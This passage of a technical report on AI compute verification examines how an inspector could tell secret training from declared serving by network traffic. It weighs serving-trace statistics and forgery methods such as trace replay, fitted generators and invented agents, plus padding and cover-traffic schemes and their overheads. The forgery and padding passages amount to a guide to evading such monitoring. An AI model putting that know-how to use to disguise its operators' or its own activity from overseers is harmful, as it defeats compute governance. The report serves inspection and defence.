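On the same schedule of one exchange per 500 steps, the reference unit would synchronize every 83 minutes and average 0.54 GB/s, more than five times its external traffic when serving. But Lucid Computing notes that a newer variant of DiLoCo sends only four bits per weight. This would reduce the average to about 0.13 GB/s, close to the 0.096 GB/s of an honest streaming service. If the copies were in different buildings and the operator spread each exchange over the whole interval, the volume of traffic at the edge would no longer distinguish training from serving. The calculation assumes that so little synchronization would work for a model more than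 eighty times the size of the one tested, which the experiment cannot establish.

### The proposed thresholds and their limits

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a default limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second between servers. An operator could ask for a higher limit by showing that its service needs it. For their own cluster, they set the rate alarm at 1 MB/s (8 megabits per second), alongside the hourly alarm at 2 GB. If the inspector enforced 1 MB/s as a hard cap, even the 16 GB gradient of an 8-billion-weight model would take almost four and a half hours to cross the link.

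These alarm thresholds would be too low for a large facility. The hourly alarm goes off at an average of 560 kB/s, so an image service that held its 700 kB/s peak for an hour would trigger it. If the inspector applied the rate alarm to external traffic, the reference unit's streamed answers alone would exceed the threshold almost a hundredfold.

The researchers say that their thresholds are specific to their models and cluster. Each model fit on one or two GPUs, or on a single server in the case of Llama 2, so the serving tests did not have to send a model's intermediate results across the link. The researchers also did not include cached context, discussed below, or observe a working data center. Their monitor covered the main network card and the connections inside each server, but not the management network. They assume that serving needs little communication, and they call it a big unknown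 whether some production service breaks that assumption. Descriptions of large services published since 2025 show that some do.

### Honest services with heavy interconnect traffic

One source of heavy traffic is a model that spans many servers. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chip that is processing a token must send data to the chips that hold the chosen experts and then collect the results. Zhao and colleagues give the quantities for DeepSeek-V3, where each token goes to nine experts in every layer. The data consist of about 7,000 numbers, at one byte each on the way out and two on the way back:

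(1 + 2) bytes × 9 × 7,000 ≈ 189 kB per token per layer

Over 61 layers, this comes to 11.5 MB for a token that reaches the user as 250 bytes of JSON. At 385,000 tokens a second, the exchange could amount to 4.4 TB/s within the reference unit, many times the average rate of gradient synchronization. The real figure is lower because some of the experts are on the same server as the chip that uses them. This traffic stays within one copy of the model, so a tap between copies would not record it, provided the inspector draws the boundary in the right place. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, 2025) describes a cloud service that runs models on a system of 48 servers with 384 chips. If the inspector divided that system into groups of 256 chips, ordinary serving traffic might cross the boundary constantly.

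The other source is the KV cache, the intermediate results a model stores for every token of a prompt so that it does not have to recompute them for each word of the answer. If one server reads the prompt and another generates the answer, the cache has to move between them. Zhao and colleagues put its size at 70 kB per token for DeepSeek-V3, 327 kB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 kB for Llama-3.1 405B. With DeepSeek-V3, the six reading servers of the reference unit would send about 31 GB/s to the generating servers.

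Other models can produce much more traffic. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measures how fast a server with eight H200 chips produces cached context. For prompts of 32,000 tokens, the rate was 60 Gb/s with MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.6 Gb/s with Ring-2.5-1T, a newer type of model designed to need less cache. A cluster of 512 GPUs that only read such prompts would have to send out 3.8 Tb/s with the first model and about 170 Gb/s with the second. For 256 GPUs, the MiniMax-M2.5 figure is about 1.9 Tb/s, or 240 GB/s, well above the 134 GB/s that a reference unit would send during training.

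The same work proposes reading long prompts in one data center and generating the answers in another. In its example, which combines measured speeds with a mathematical model, 32 GPUs send an average of 13 Gb/s to the second site. This is 17 times the external traffic that Cankaya calculates for a unit with eight times as many GPUs.

AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and add a little text at each one, increase the load. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the average step added 429 tokens to a context of about 32,700, so the service could load 98.7 percent of the context from its cache. Fetching this data saturated the reading servers' 400 Gb/s storage connections, so an inspector who expects an agent service's storage links to be mostly idle could be wrong. But the researchers recorded these tasks during DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, a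 form of training, so heavy cache traffic does not prove that the users are real.

In *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, Yoon and Yu (2026) calculate that when an agent session moves to a different generating server between steps, the reading side would need to send a median of 28.6 GB/s per H100 while it processes the new text. By comparison, gradient synchronization averages about 1 GB/s per GPU in the example above. They also analyze a week of production records from one application at Alibaba, where moving the cache took 1.10 times as long as reading the prompts in the median hour.

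### Telling heavy serving from training

| Activity of the reference unit | Where the traffic appears | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming answers to users | Edge | 0.096 GB/s out |
| Training, synchronizing every 10 seconds | Between copies | 268 GB/s, half in each direction |
| DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps | Between copies | 0.54 GB/s, half in each direction |
| Moving cached context, DeepSeek-V3 | From reading to generating servers | 31 GB/s |
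| Only reading long prompts, MiniMax-M2.5 | From reading to generating servers | About 240 GB/s out |
| Exchanging data with experts, DeepSeek-V3 | Within one copy | Up to 4,400 GB/s |

An inspector can't treat high volume on the interconnect as proof of training without knowing which machines share a copy of the model and which ones read prompts for others. Short bursts are not proof either, since Wu and colleagues observed bursts of less than a millisecond on DeepSeek's compute network during serving.

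The direction of traffic is more informative. Cached context normally flows from reading servers to generating servers, while gradient synchronization sends similar amounts both ways. Some serving systems reduce this difference without being designed to hide anything. Wu and colleagues' system, for example, loads part of the cache through the generating servers and passes it back to the reading servers, to use idle storage connections.

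An operator can also keep most cached context off the links between units by placing each request's reading and generating servers in the same unit. Keeping each session on one generating server reduces the traffic further. In Yoon and Yu's simulation of that policy, only 7.6 percent of agent steps had to fetch their context from elsewhere. An inspector could reasonably ask for this arrangement, although it limits the operator's freedom to balance the load.

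If cached context still crosses the boundary, its volume should be proportional to the number of tokens the service reads. Suppose a unit sends out 134 GB/s and the operator attributes all of it to DeepSeek-V3's cache. At 70 kB per token, the unit would have to read 1.9 million tokens a second, enough to occupy about 26 of its 32 servers. The edge tap should then show about 7.6 MB/s of prompts arriving for that unit, unless the service stores long conversations itself and receives only the new text.

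## Testing whether a request stream looks like real users

An operator who wants to pass training off as serving can have its own computers send enough prompts to match the declared volume. The inspector then has to check whether the prompts arrive the way real customers' prompts do. Several companies have released records of real requests, mainly to help engineers design faster serving systems. These records show how honest traffic behaves, but an operator can also study or copy them.

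### The published traces

A serving trace records the timing and length of each request and answer, and usually which model was used. It leaves out the text to protect customers' privacy.

*BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) is the baseline for comparison in later studies. Its trace covers 10.31 million requests over 213 days, or only about one every two seconds. The requests came from a regional provider with more than 3,000 users that built its services on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI platform. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses far more data, with 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud over four months. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.48 billion requests over four months from a global marketplace where customers choose among dozens of models.

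The longest large trace comes from Chutes, a platform that hosts models for its users. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) describe 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users between April 2025 and April 2026. They have released the whole trace, including anonymous user codes.

### Features of real requests

**Daily and weekly rhythm.** People send more requests when they are awake and at work. Load on Alibaba's services peaked in the afternoon and dropped in the early morning. Traffic on Chutes followed a daily and weekly cycle all year, peaking on weekday afternoons and evenings in Universal Time. But Zhang and colleagues saw no pronounced daily cycle in the number of requests on their marketplace, which they attribute to its global customer base. Automated requests can also obscure the cycle. In the *BurstGPT* trace, chat followed the working week, while requests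 that programs sent through an API came in irregular bursts. Flat traffic would therefore contradict a claim to run a chat app for one country, but not a claim to serve developers worldwide.

**Gaps between requests.** The usual measure of burstiness is the coefficient of variation (CV):

CV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Suppose six requests arrive with gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 seconds. The average gap is 4 seconds. The squared differences from that average are 9, 9, 9, 9 and 144, which average 36, so the standard deviation is 6 and the coefficient of variation (CV) is 6 / 4 = 1.5. If the requests came exactly four seconds apart, the CV would be 0. Purely random arrivals (a Poisson process) have a CV of 1.

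Xiang and colleagues often found a coefficient of variation (CV) above 1, but the values changed from day to day. Alibaba's largest general-purpose model received bursty traffic on Monday and Tuesday and steady traffic by Thursday. A role-playing service was not bursty at any point in the day they studied, and requests to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were close to purely random. On Chutes, most models had a CV above 1, and busy periods tended to follow busy periods.

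A CV near 1 therefore doesn't prove that the traffic is forged, and a higher CV is easy to fake. Engineers often model bursty gaps between requests with a gamma distribution, which has a CV of 1/√α, where α is its shape parameter. A script that draws its gaps from this distribution with α = 0.44 will produce a CV of about 1.5.

Zhang and colleagues found a feature that such a script would miss. They counted requests in one-millisecond slots and divided the variance of the counts by their average. This ratio is 1 for purely random arrivals, but it was higher for conventional models with fewer than 10 billion weights because several requests often arrived at the same instant. The other models received too few requests for this to matter. The test therefore suits only busy services, and a gateway that re-times packets before they reach the tap would erase the evidence.

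Zhang and colleagues also report a CV, but theirs describes the number of requests per second rather than the gaps between requests. Even when arrivals are purely random, this CV falls as traffic grows, from 1 at one request per second to 0.1 at a hundred. An inspector who confused the two measures could wrongly conclude that a busy service's traffic is suspiciously smooth.

**Prompt and answer lengths.** Most prompts are fairly short, and a few are extremely long. Average lengths also change during the day, by a factor of up to 1.63 for prompts and 1.46 for answers in Alibaba's data. The two can move in opposite directions. For one model, the average prompt grew by 13 percent between midnight and the afternoon, while the average answer shrank by 18 percent.

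Studies disagree about how closely the lengths of a prompt and its answer are related. Wang, Kang and colleagues found a linear relationship for ChatGPT, while Xiang and colleagues found only a weak one. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the pattern depended on the model. With small conventional models, the median answer was longest for prompts of 1,500 to 2,000 tokens and more than 60 percent shorter for very long prompts. With large mixture-of-experts models, the median answer kept getting longer as prompts did, then leveled off. An inspector should therefore compare lengths with those from a similar model rather than rely on a general rule.

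**Follow-up turns.** More than 35 percent of the conversations in the *BurstGPT* trace ended after one request, and three-quarters had four or fewer. The share of requests that belong to longer conversations varies widely between traces. It was almost 10 percent for DeepSeek-R1 on Alibaba's cloud, 34.3 and 26.1 percent in the traces from two organizations that *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) describes, and below 0.1 percent in a trace of business API requests in *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025).

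Follow-up requests have a pattern of lengths that unrelated requests lack. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the software usually resends the whole conversation each time. If a 1,000-token prompt receives a 300-token answer, the next prompt should be longer than 1,300 tokens. Nixon and colleagues used this rule to reconstruct conversations, matching only requests from the same user to the same model. An inspector with similar records could do the same without reading any text, but the tap has to be at a point where the full conversation is visible, and the rule fails for services that shorten or summarize old messages.

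**Shared prefixes.** Many prompts begin with the same text as an earlier prompt, so the service can reuse its cached context for that part. On Chutes, most requests reused cached context for either almost all of their prompt or almost none of it. In the business API trace, 97 percent of cache hits came from single-turn requests rather than conversations, mainly because programs put the same system prompt (standing instructions) before each request. If an operator fed a model unrelated questions from a public dataset, the prompts would share too little text to look like real users' requests.

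A few clients can send a large share of a model's requests. For one Alibaba model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90 percent of the requests. Each of these large clients was quite stable, and the character of the overall traffic changed mainly because some of them sent requests faster or slower. As a result, a change in the request rate often came with a change in average length. Traffic to DeepSeek-R1 was less concentrated, but 10 of its 25,913 clients still sent half of the requests.

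A provider with many models also has to account for how their activity varies together. *Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studied four traces lasting from 11 days to 16 months. On average, between 23 and 50 percent of the models were active at once, and the set of active models changed 54 to 766 times an hour.

**Failures, cancellations and retries.** When a request fails, a program typically tries again within moments. A person who loses interest closes the window, and the service can stop generating. The timing of these events depends on how the service is performing, so they are hard to script. There appear to be no published figures on how often users cancel or retry. The nearest evidence comes from Wang, Kang and colleagues, who recorded an average failure rate of more than 5 percent for ChatGPT conversations. A service with better capacity planning might have far fewer failures.

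### A testing procedure

Before the inspector examines any data, the operator should declare which models it serves, whether its customers are mostly people or programs, and where they are. Otherwise the operator could explain away each anomaly with whichever kind of customer fits. The inspector then records the arrival time, lengths, model and client code of every request at the front-end network. Four weeks is a sensible minimum, since it includes each weekday four times. The inspector can then compute these statistics:

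| Feature | Statistic | Window | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | Requests per hour | Four weeks or more | Declared customers and time zones |
| Burstiness | CV of the gaps | Every 5 minutes | Earlier weeks and similar services |
| Simultaneous arrivals | Variance of counts divided by their average | 1-millisecond slots | Similar busy services |
| Length | Distribution of prompt and answer lengths, separately and together | Hourly and monthly | Similar models in the same months |
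| Load and length | Average length at each request rate | 3 seconds | Earlier weeks |
| Conversations | Number of turns, time between turns, growth of the prompt | Whole conversations | The length rule and similar services |
| Shared prefixes | Share of each prompt that the cache supplies | Daily | The declared application |
| Clients | Share of requests from the largest clients, and each one's own pattern | Daily and monthly | Customer records |
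| Failures | Time from a failed request to a near-identical one | Minutes | The same client's usual behavior |

Several of these windows come from the trace studies. Xiang et al. and Zhang et al. both measured burstiness over five-minute windows, and Xiang et al. used the three-second window to compare real traffic with artificial traffic.

The inspector can compare two distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance. For every possible length or gap, the inspector calculates the share of requests at or below that value in each dataset. The KS distance is the largest difference between the two shares. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

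The inspector should use the distance and ignore the significance test that usually comes with it, because with millions of requests even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Xiang and colleagues obtained extremely small p-values for every standard distribution they fitted to real traffic, so an inspector who relied on p-values would reject honest services too.

A better way to set the limits is to run the tests on services known to be honest and measure how much their results vary. Adding more tests also raises the chance of flagging an honest service. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly flags 1 percent of honest services, about 18 percent of them (1 − 0.99²⁰) will fail at least one test. An unusual result should therefore be a reason to ask questions and run further checks, not to accuse the operator.

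Reference traces go out of date quickly. On Chutes, the median answer length fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100 within a year, while the median prompt length stayed in the thousands. The most popular models also changed. An inspector who judged traffic from April 2026 by figures from April 2025 would have flagged an honest platform. The service's own past traffic is a closer match, but it helps only if the inspector has confirmed that the customers were real then. Keeping some reference traces confidential would also help, because an operator can tune a forgery to any published one.

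Even a good reference will not cover every unusual pattern that real users produce. Nixon and colleagues found one popular model whose users were mostly quiet and then became active together in the middle of the month. They suggest that related accounts or coordinated applications might explain this pattern, which an inspector might well have mistaken for faked traffic.

### Why imitations of live protocols failed

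The closest precedent comes from research on internet censorship. Around 2012, developers built tools that disguised forbidden traffic as something a censor would allow, such as a Skype video call. *The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) tested three of these tools and found that even a weak observer could recognize a single disguised session.

The two tools that imitated Skype passed the statistical tests because they copied the sizes and timing of real Skype packets, but they failed on other details. A real Skype call has a second, quieter connection that carries control messages, and the imitations had none. A dummy connection would still have been detectable. When the researchers dropped a few packets from a real call, activity on the control connection jumped, while a dummy would have continued as before. One of the two tools could also disguise traffic as web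 browsing, but its imitation web server reported success in response to requests for a page that didn't exist.

Houmansadr and colleagues concluded that imitation is fundamentally flawed because the imitator has to reproduce every detail, including reactions to errors and to other connections, while the observer needs to find only a few discrepancies. They also argued that partial imitation is worse than none because its odd combination of features is easier to recognize. The same could be true of a data center. One with little traffic might have too few customers, but a request stream with a perfect daily rhythm and no follow-up questions is harder to explain.

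"The Parrot is Dead" recommended running the real protocol and hiding the data inside it. Kadianakis (2013), replying to a thread about the paper on the mailing list of the Tor anonymity network, drew the same lesson and proposed using a real browser and a real web server.

A data center operator is well placed to follow this advice because it already has real serving software and real models. It can respond to scripted questions with real answers, errors and delays. The protocol would then be authentic, and the inspector would have to look for flaws in how the operator imitates users. If the operator instead sends dummy data without running a model, it faces all the difficulties that defeated the Skype imitations.

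### Simple random arrivals

The crudest forgery sends prompts from a public collection at random times. It has no daily rhythm, no large clients and no conversations, and its prompts share little text. The large trace studies all found more complicated patterns, which is strong evidence that most real services look different from this forgery. The main exception is the gaps between requests. The DeepSeek-R1 traffic shows that these can look random in real services too, so an inspector shouldn't rely on their coefficient of variation (CV) alone.

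Adding a daily rhythm to artificial traffic is not enough to make it look like real users. Xiang and colleagues built artificial traffic that matched the overall statistics of a real service, including the rise and fall of the request rate. Over three-second windows, it barely reproduced the link between request rate and average length, because it modeled all customers together instead of separately. In real traffic, a burst often comes from one large client with its own typical prompts.

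*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two other patterns that tests with artificial arrivals do not reproduce. The study covered 178,799 production sessions from a single day, which often sat idle for minutes or hours between steps. Different users also asked for the same things. In one search service, 27 percent of the distinct queries recurred, and these accounted for 67.3 percent of all search calls.

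### Fitted generators

A fitted generator is a program that learns the statistics of real traffic and produces new requests with similar statistics. Engineers use generators to test serving systems, and some generators are simple. In *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution*, Katageri, Rani and Sengupta (2026) use one that switches at random between two rates, 50 and 120 requests per second. Real traffic has many more levels, but they say they are not trying to reproduce a particular service.

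Better generators are already public. Zhang and colleagues fitted one to their marketplace data and found that its request rate closely resembled that of the real trace. This is limited evidence of realism because they compared only 1,000 requests for each type of model, using plots of requests per second. Each artificial request has only an arrival time, two lengths, a model and a task, so the stream would fail the tests for users and conversations.

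Xiang and colleagues' generator is harder to detect because it creates each client separately and then combines them. It reproduced the real relationship between rate and length much more closely than the simpler method did, and it can also produce conversations with a shared history. An inspector would have to look for features it wasn't designed to copy, such as the coordinated shifts between models that Yu and colleagues describe, or changes over many months. But no one seems to have tested whether an inspector could tell its output from real traces, so any claim that these features would expose it is a guess. Generators will probably improve, since engineers want realistic tests for their own reasons.

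### Replaying an old trace

Replaying the log of a real service reproduces rhythm, bursts, lengths and clients together, including features nobody has thought to measure, so it is statistically the most convincing of the three forgeries. Its main weakness is repetition. Houmansadr and colleagues point out that genuine traffic from the same source is unlikely ever to repeat its timing and sizes exactly, so an observer who has the original recording can look for exact matches. An inspector can check new traffic against all public traces and the operator's own past traffic.

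Public traces are also too small for a large facility. The year of Chutes traffic averages about 1.13 million input tokens and 80,000 output tokens per second. At the speeds that DeepSeek has published for its own servers, this would occupy

1,130,000 / 73,700 + 80,000 / 14,800 ≈ 21 servers

or about two-thirds of the reference unit. A facility with 200,000 chips has 25,000 such servers, so it would need about 1,200 copies of the trace running at once. The estimate is rough, because the models on Chutes differ in cost, but that many copies would be easy to find unless the operator altered them.

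Speeding up the trace causes other errors. Xiang and colleagues needed about ten times as many multi-turn requests for one experiment. When they compressed time, the traffic became far burstier than the original. A user who took 100 seconds to reply would now take about 10. The traffic was smoother when they spaced the conversations more closely but left the pauses inside them unchanged, so a careful operator could avoid this error.

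A government could also obtain unpublished logs from large domestic companies, which would give it enough material without duplicates. The inspector would then have to look for signs that the traffic is old. Last year's traffic has holiday patterns on the wrong dates, and its answers may be longer than people now request.

Recorded requests also don't adapt to the current model's answers. If the current model gives a 500-token answer where the old one gave 300, a real follow-up would include the new answer, but the recorded follow-up contains the old one. The length rule or a comparison of hashes could reveal the mismatch.

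With an inline tap, the inspector could run a more active test, similar to dropping packets in the Skype experiments. They could hold back a few answers for several seconds and see whether the follow-ups also came later, as they would if real users or programs were waiting for an answer before continuing. Requests sent on a fixed schedule would not be delayed. These tests would probably work against an unaltered replay, though nobody appears to have tried them on serving traffic. An operator could defeat them by waiting for each new answer and inserting it into the conversation before continuing.

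### What agents do to these tests

AI agents make it harder to define a normal customer, because software sends most of their requests. In coding agents, a person starts the first step, and the results of tools, such as a file search or a program run, trigger the later ones (*TraceLab*, 2026). *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) measured this in more than 121 million calls to models behind Microsoft's office products. Software issued 89 percent of the calls in a research agent, and 60 percent even in an ordinary workplace chat service.

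Some legitimate tasks start automatically, without a person. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11.7 million requests over two weeks from a general-purpose agent platform with over 10,000 GPUs. Automatic triggers started 35.8 percent of the tasks, spread fairly evenly over the day. Much of this work ran on a schedule, and 88.3 percent of recurring tasks belonged to groups that typically repeated at least every half hour. An inspector who expected human customers might recognize such regular activity as scripted without realizing that it was legitimate.

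Requests on the same platform still followed a human rhythm, falling on weekday nights to 17.6 percent of their daytime level, because people started most tasks. The inspector should therefore test the daily rhythm only on requests that open a new task or follow a person's message. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a service can work out the turn number from the messages in each request, which makes it possible to separate first requests from later ones. But it may take the operator's records to tell whether a person or a timer sent the first request.

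Agent traffic also has patterns that a careless forgery would lack. In the Microsoft research agent, the median context grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth call. In two hours of peak traffic from a coding-agent product, Wang, Lin and colleagues found that services could reuse over 80 percent of the prompt tokens, compared with 54 to 62 percent in chat. About two-thirds of the reuse came from earlier turns of the same session and 18 to 20 percent from shared system prompts. Of all the reuse, 90 percent occurred within roughly 100 seconds. If the provider also runs the agents' tools, the edge tap should show web searches and page downloads between the calls.

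But these patterns are much easier to produce than human behavior. The operator can install ordinary agent software and give it invented tasks. The agents will wait for each answer, build up context, call tools and retry after errors, just as they would for a paying customer. The operator would still have to invent a plausible mix of clients and tasks, and running the agents would use chips that could otherwise be used for training. But a single session may be statistically indistinguishable from real use, because only the customer behind it is fake.

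## How padding and cover traffic work, and what they cost

Sending dummy data takes far less computing than running invented agents. Privacy researchers have designed many ways to add it to a connection, mostly for people who browse the web through the Tor network or a virtual private network (VPN). They have also measured the overhead of these methods.

The usual measure is bandwidth overhead:

bandwidth overhead = dummy bytes sent / real bytes sent × 100%

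If a protected connection sends 3 MB to deliver a 1 MB page, the bandwidth overhead is 200 percent. Some papers instead give the ratio of total data to real data, which here would be 3. The other main overhead is delay, which researchers usually express as the percentage increase in page load time.

In *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues list four features that an observer can extract from a sequence of encrypted packets: which packet sizes occur, how often each size occurs, the order of the packets, and the time between them. Any two different sequences differ in at least one of these features, so a perfect disguise has to hide all four. Many early schemes dealt only with packet sizes.

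### Padding and reshaping individual packets

The simplest rule rounds up the size of every packet. One version pads each packet to 1,500 bytes, the usual maximum on Ethernet, and another pads it to the next power of two. A 200-byte packet would grow to 1,500 bytes under the first rule (650 percent overhead) and to 256 bytes under the second (28 percent). The overhead depends on the traffic, because large downloads consist mostly of full packets that need no padding. Tor has a similar effect because it carries all data in cells of 512 bytes. Cai and colleagues put its overhead at 25 percent.

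A provider might pad packets for honest reasons, such as hiding the length of each word in a streamed answer. If the reference unit padded its 250-byte token messages to 1,500 bytes, its external traffic would rise from 0.77 to about 4.6 Gb/s, which a 10 Gb/s network card could still carry. But padding each packet doesn't change the number of packets, so an observer could still count them to estimate the number of tokens.

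Traffic morphing makes one web page look like another that the user picks, by padding or splitting packets until their sizes follow the same distribution as the target page's. Cai and colleagues used Google's home page as the target in their simulation. Of all the web defenses, morphing is the closest in purpose to making training look like serving. However, it copies only packet sizes, so a large page disguised as Google's still sends far more data than Google's does. Juarez, Imani and colleagues (2015), in *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense*, add that morphing needs an up-to-date database of target pages. An operator imitating a chat service would also have to keep its target up to date, since users' habits change within months.

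### Sending at a constant rate

In 2012 Dyer and colleagues proposed a much stricter scheme called BuFLO (Buffered Fixed-Length Obfuscator). It has three settings: a packet size *d*, an interval *ρ* and a minimum duration *τ*. In a strong configuration, these are 1,500 bytes, 20 milliseconds and 10 seconds. The algorithm runs in both directions:

1. When a page starts to load, start a clock that ticks once every *ρ*.
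2. At each tick, send one packet of exactly *d* bytes. Fill it with real data if any are waiting, and with dummy data otherwise.
3. Hold back any real data that do not fit until the next tick.
4. After time *τ*, stop as soon as no real data remain.

With these settings, each direction carries 50 packets, or 75 kB, per second. Suppose a page requires 300 kB of downloads and 30 kB of requests. The download takes at least 4 seconds, but BuFLO keeps sending for 10 seconds and transmits 750 kB each way:

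(1,500 − 330) / 330 ≈ 355% overhead

A larger page, with 1,500 kB of downloads and 100 kB of requests, takes 20 seconds to send. BuFLO then sends 3,000 kB in total, and the overhead falls to 88 percent. But the transmission lasts longer than the minimum, so its duration reveals the approximate size of the page.

Published overheads vary widely with the settings and the web pages tested. In *New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson (2014) list Dyer's simulated results for eight configurations of BuFLO, with overheads from 94 to 419 percent. They also built a practical variant, CS-BuFLO, which adapts its rate to network congestion and to the speed of the page. It adapts slowly and in coarse steps because following the page closely would reproduce the pattern it is supposed to hide. In tests with real connections, CS-BuFLO had an overhead of about 130 to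 180 percent, and pages took 2.7 to 3.4 times as long to load as over an ordinary encrypted connection.

Cai and colleagues designed Tamaraw to fix BuFLO's problem with long pages. Tamaraw sends 750-byte packets, one every 6 milliseconds to the user and one every 20 milliseconds from the user, because browsers receive more than they send. When the page is complete, it adds dummy packets until the count in each direction is a multiple of 100. Pages with 437 and 460 incoming packets would both end at 500, so the incoming count would no longer distinguish them.

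These schemes can, to some extent, trade bandwidth for delay. A slower clock leaves fewer empty slots to fill with dummy data but makes real data wait longer. When Juarez and colleagues ran Tamaraw with a much slower clock, its bandwidth overhead was only 38 percent, but pages took three times as long to load. In the same comparison, BuFLO's bandwidth overhead was 348 percent, and pages took about two and a half times as long.

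### Filling gaps and adding random bursts

Delays this long annoy people who are browsing, so other schemes send real data immediately and only add dummy packets. Juarez and colleagues' scheme, WTF-PAD, fills unusually long gaps in the traffic. After each real packet, it draws a random waiting time from a distribution based on ordinary web browsing. If another real packet arrives before the time is up, it draws a new time. Otherwise it sends a dummy packet, followed by more at short intervals, to imitate a burst of real data. The fake burst ends when the software draws a "stop" token or real traffic resumes.

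WTF-PAD increased bandwidth use by 54 percent and added no delay. In a test with 100 sites, it reduced the accuracy of the best attack then available from 91 percent to about 20 percent. More padding lowered the accuracy to about 15 percent, after which further padding increased bandwidth use without reducing accuracy. A later attack was over 90 percent accurate against WTF-PAD.

FRONT puts most of its dummy packets near the start of a page load, where its designers found the most revealing features. Witwer (2023), in *State Machine Frameworks for Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, sets out the procedure. Before each download, both ends draw a random number of dummy packets, up to a fixed budget, and a random time *w*. They then schedule each dummy at a time drawn from a Rayleigh distribution, a bell-like curve with a long tail that peaks at *w*. The share of dummies scheduled before time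 *t* is

1 − e^(−*t*² / 2*w*²)

or 39 percent by time *w* and 86 percent by 2*w*. Because the number and timing change with every visit, an observer can't learn one fixed pattern and subtract it. But FRONT protects the opening seconds of a short exchange, and a training run repeats the same step for weeks.

*Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses* (Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues, 2026) randomizes the defense itself. Its software generates small random programs that react to events, such as the arrival of a packet, by sending dummy packets or briefly blocking traffic. It tests each program on a few recorded connections and keeps those that stay within set limits on extra data and delay. A pool of 1,000 programs for each end of the connection, with up to five running at once at each end, gives about 7 × 10²⁵ combinations. Every connection can therefore have a different defense, so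 that an observer can't train a classifier on the exact one in use.

The VPN company Mullvad has offered this system for about a year, and also pads every packet to the maximum size. Thousands of customers use the system daily, so randomized padding can work in a commercial service, although the published overheads come from simulations.

Pulls and colleagues compared several schemes on the same recorded visits to 95 websites, first with unlimited network capacity and then with a bottleneck, and tuned each scheme for each case. RegulaTor, which appears in the table, starts sending at a high rate and gradually slows down.

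| Scheme | Overhead, unlimited link | Added delay, unlimited link | Overhead, bottleneck | Added delay, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 73% | 0% | 18% | 111% |
| Per-connection schemes, padding only | 59% | 0% | 64% | 44% |
| RegulaTor | 90% | 8% | 39% | 133% |
| Per-connection schemes with blocking | 98% | 68% | 79% | 124% |
| Tamaraw | 129% | 73% | 128% | 147% |

Dummy packets add delay unless the link has room for them. The simulated delays with a bottleneck are probably too high, because the simulator is designed to overestimate them, and they depend heavily on the traffic. On a second set of recordings, FRONT's delay was only 3 percent. The schemes that delay real traffic have higher overhead but protect better. With longer training, the best classifier recognized more than 90 percent of visits under every padding-only scheme.

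A data center with spare network capacity is closer to the unlimited case. Its operator could add dummy traffic without slowing real traffic, but would then depend on the type of scheme that offers less protection.

### The minimum cost of protection

Tests against current attacks can make a scheme look more secure than it is, because improved attacks may later succeed. Cai and colleagues avoided this by defining security against an ideal attacker, who knows how likely each page is to produce each possible sequence of packets and always makes the best guess.

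Suppose a user visits one of *n* websites, each equally likely. A defense is ε-secure if the ideal attacker names the right site with a probability of at most ε. This probability is averaged over all the sites, so a defense can be ε-secure even if a few sites remain easy to recognize. A stricter definition requires the attacker's success rate to be at most ε for every site. An operator hiding one training run would need to meet the stricter definition, because it gains nothing if other facilities are hard to identify.

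Cai and colleagues proved that any ε-secure defense has a minimum bandwidth overhead. Their argument starts with a weaker attacker who sees only the total number of bytes. A defense that works against every attacker must also work against this one. If padding can only add data, the defense has to put the sites into groups and pad each site to the size of the largest in its group. The attacker can then identify the group but has to guess within it, so the average success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of sites. To keep that rate at or below ε for *n* sites, the defense can use at most ε*n* groups.

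For example, take four pages of 1, 2, 5 and 6 MB, or 14 MB in total. Limiting the attacker to 50 percent allows two groups. The cheapest choice pairs the 1 MB page with the 2 MB page and the 5 MB page with the 6 MB page:

2 + 2 + 6 + 6 = 16 MB, or 14% overhead

Limiting the attacker to 25 percent, which is no better than chance, allows only one group. All four pages then need 6 MB each:

4 × 6 = 24 MB, or 71% overhead

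No defense can do better, however it arranges the packets. The proof assumes that each page has a fixed size and that the defense doesn't compress or shorten it. Real pages vary in size, but for just over half of those in the study, the standard deviation was less than 11 percent of the average.

The table compares the overhead of actual schemes with this minimum for 800 popular websites. The last column gives the minimum for each scheme, calculated by dividing the scheme's overhead by the published ratio of that overhead to the minimum.

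| Scheme | Bandwidth overhead | Attacker's success rate (ε) | Minimum overhead for the same ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamaraw | 199% | 3.4% | About 6% |
| Tamaraw, stronger settings | 687% | 0.4% | About 100% |
| BuFLO | 199% | 41.5% | About 0.1% |
| Tor | 25% | 77.5% | About 0.05% |

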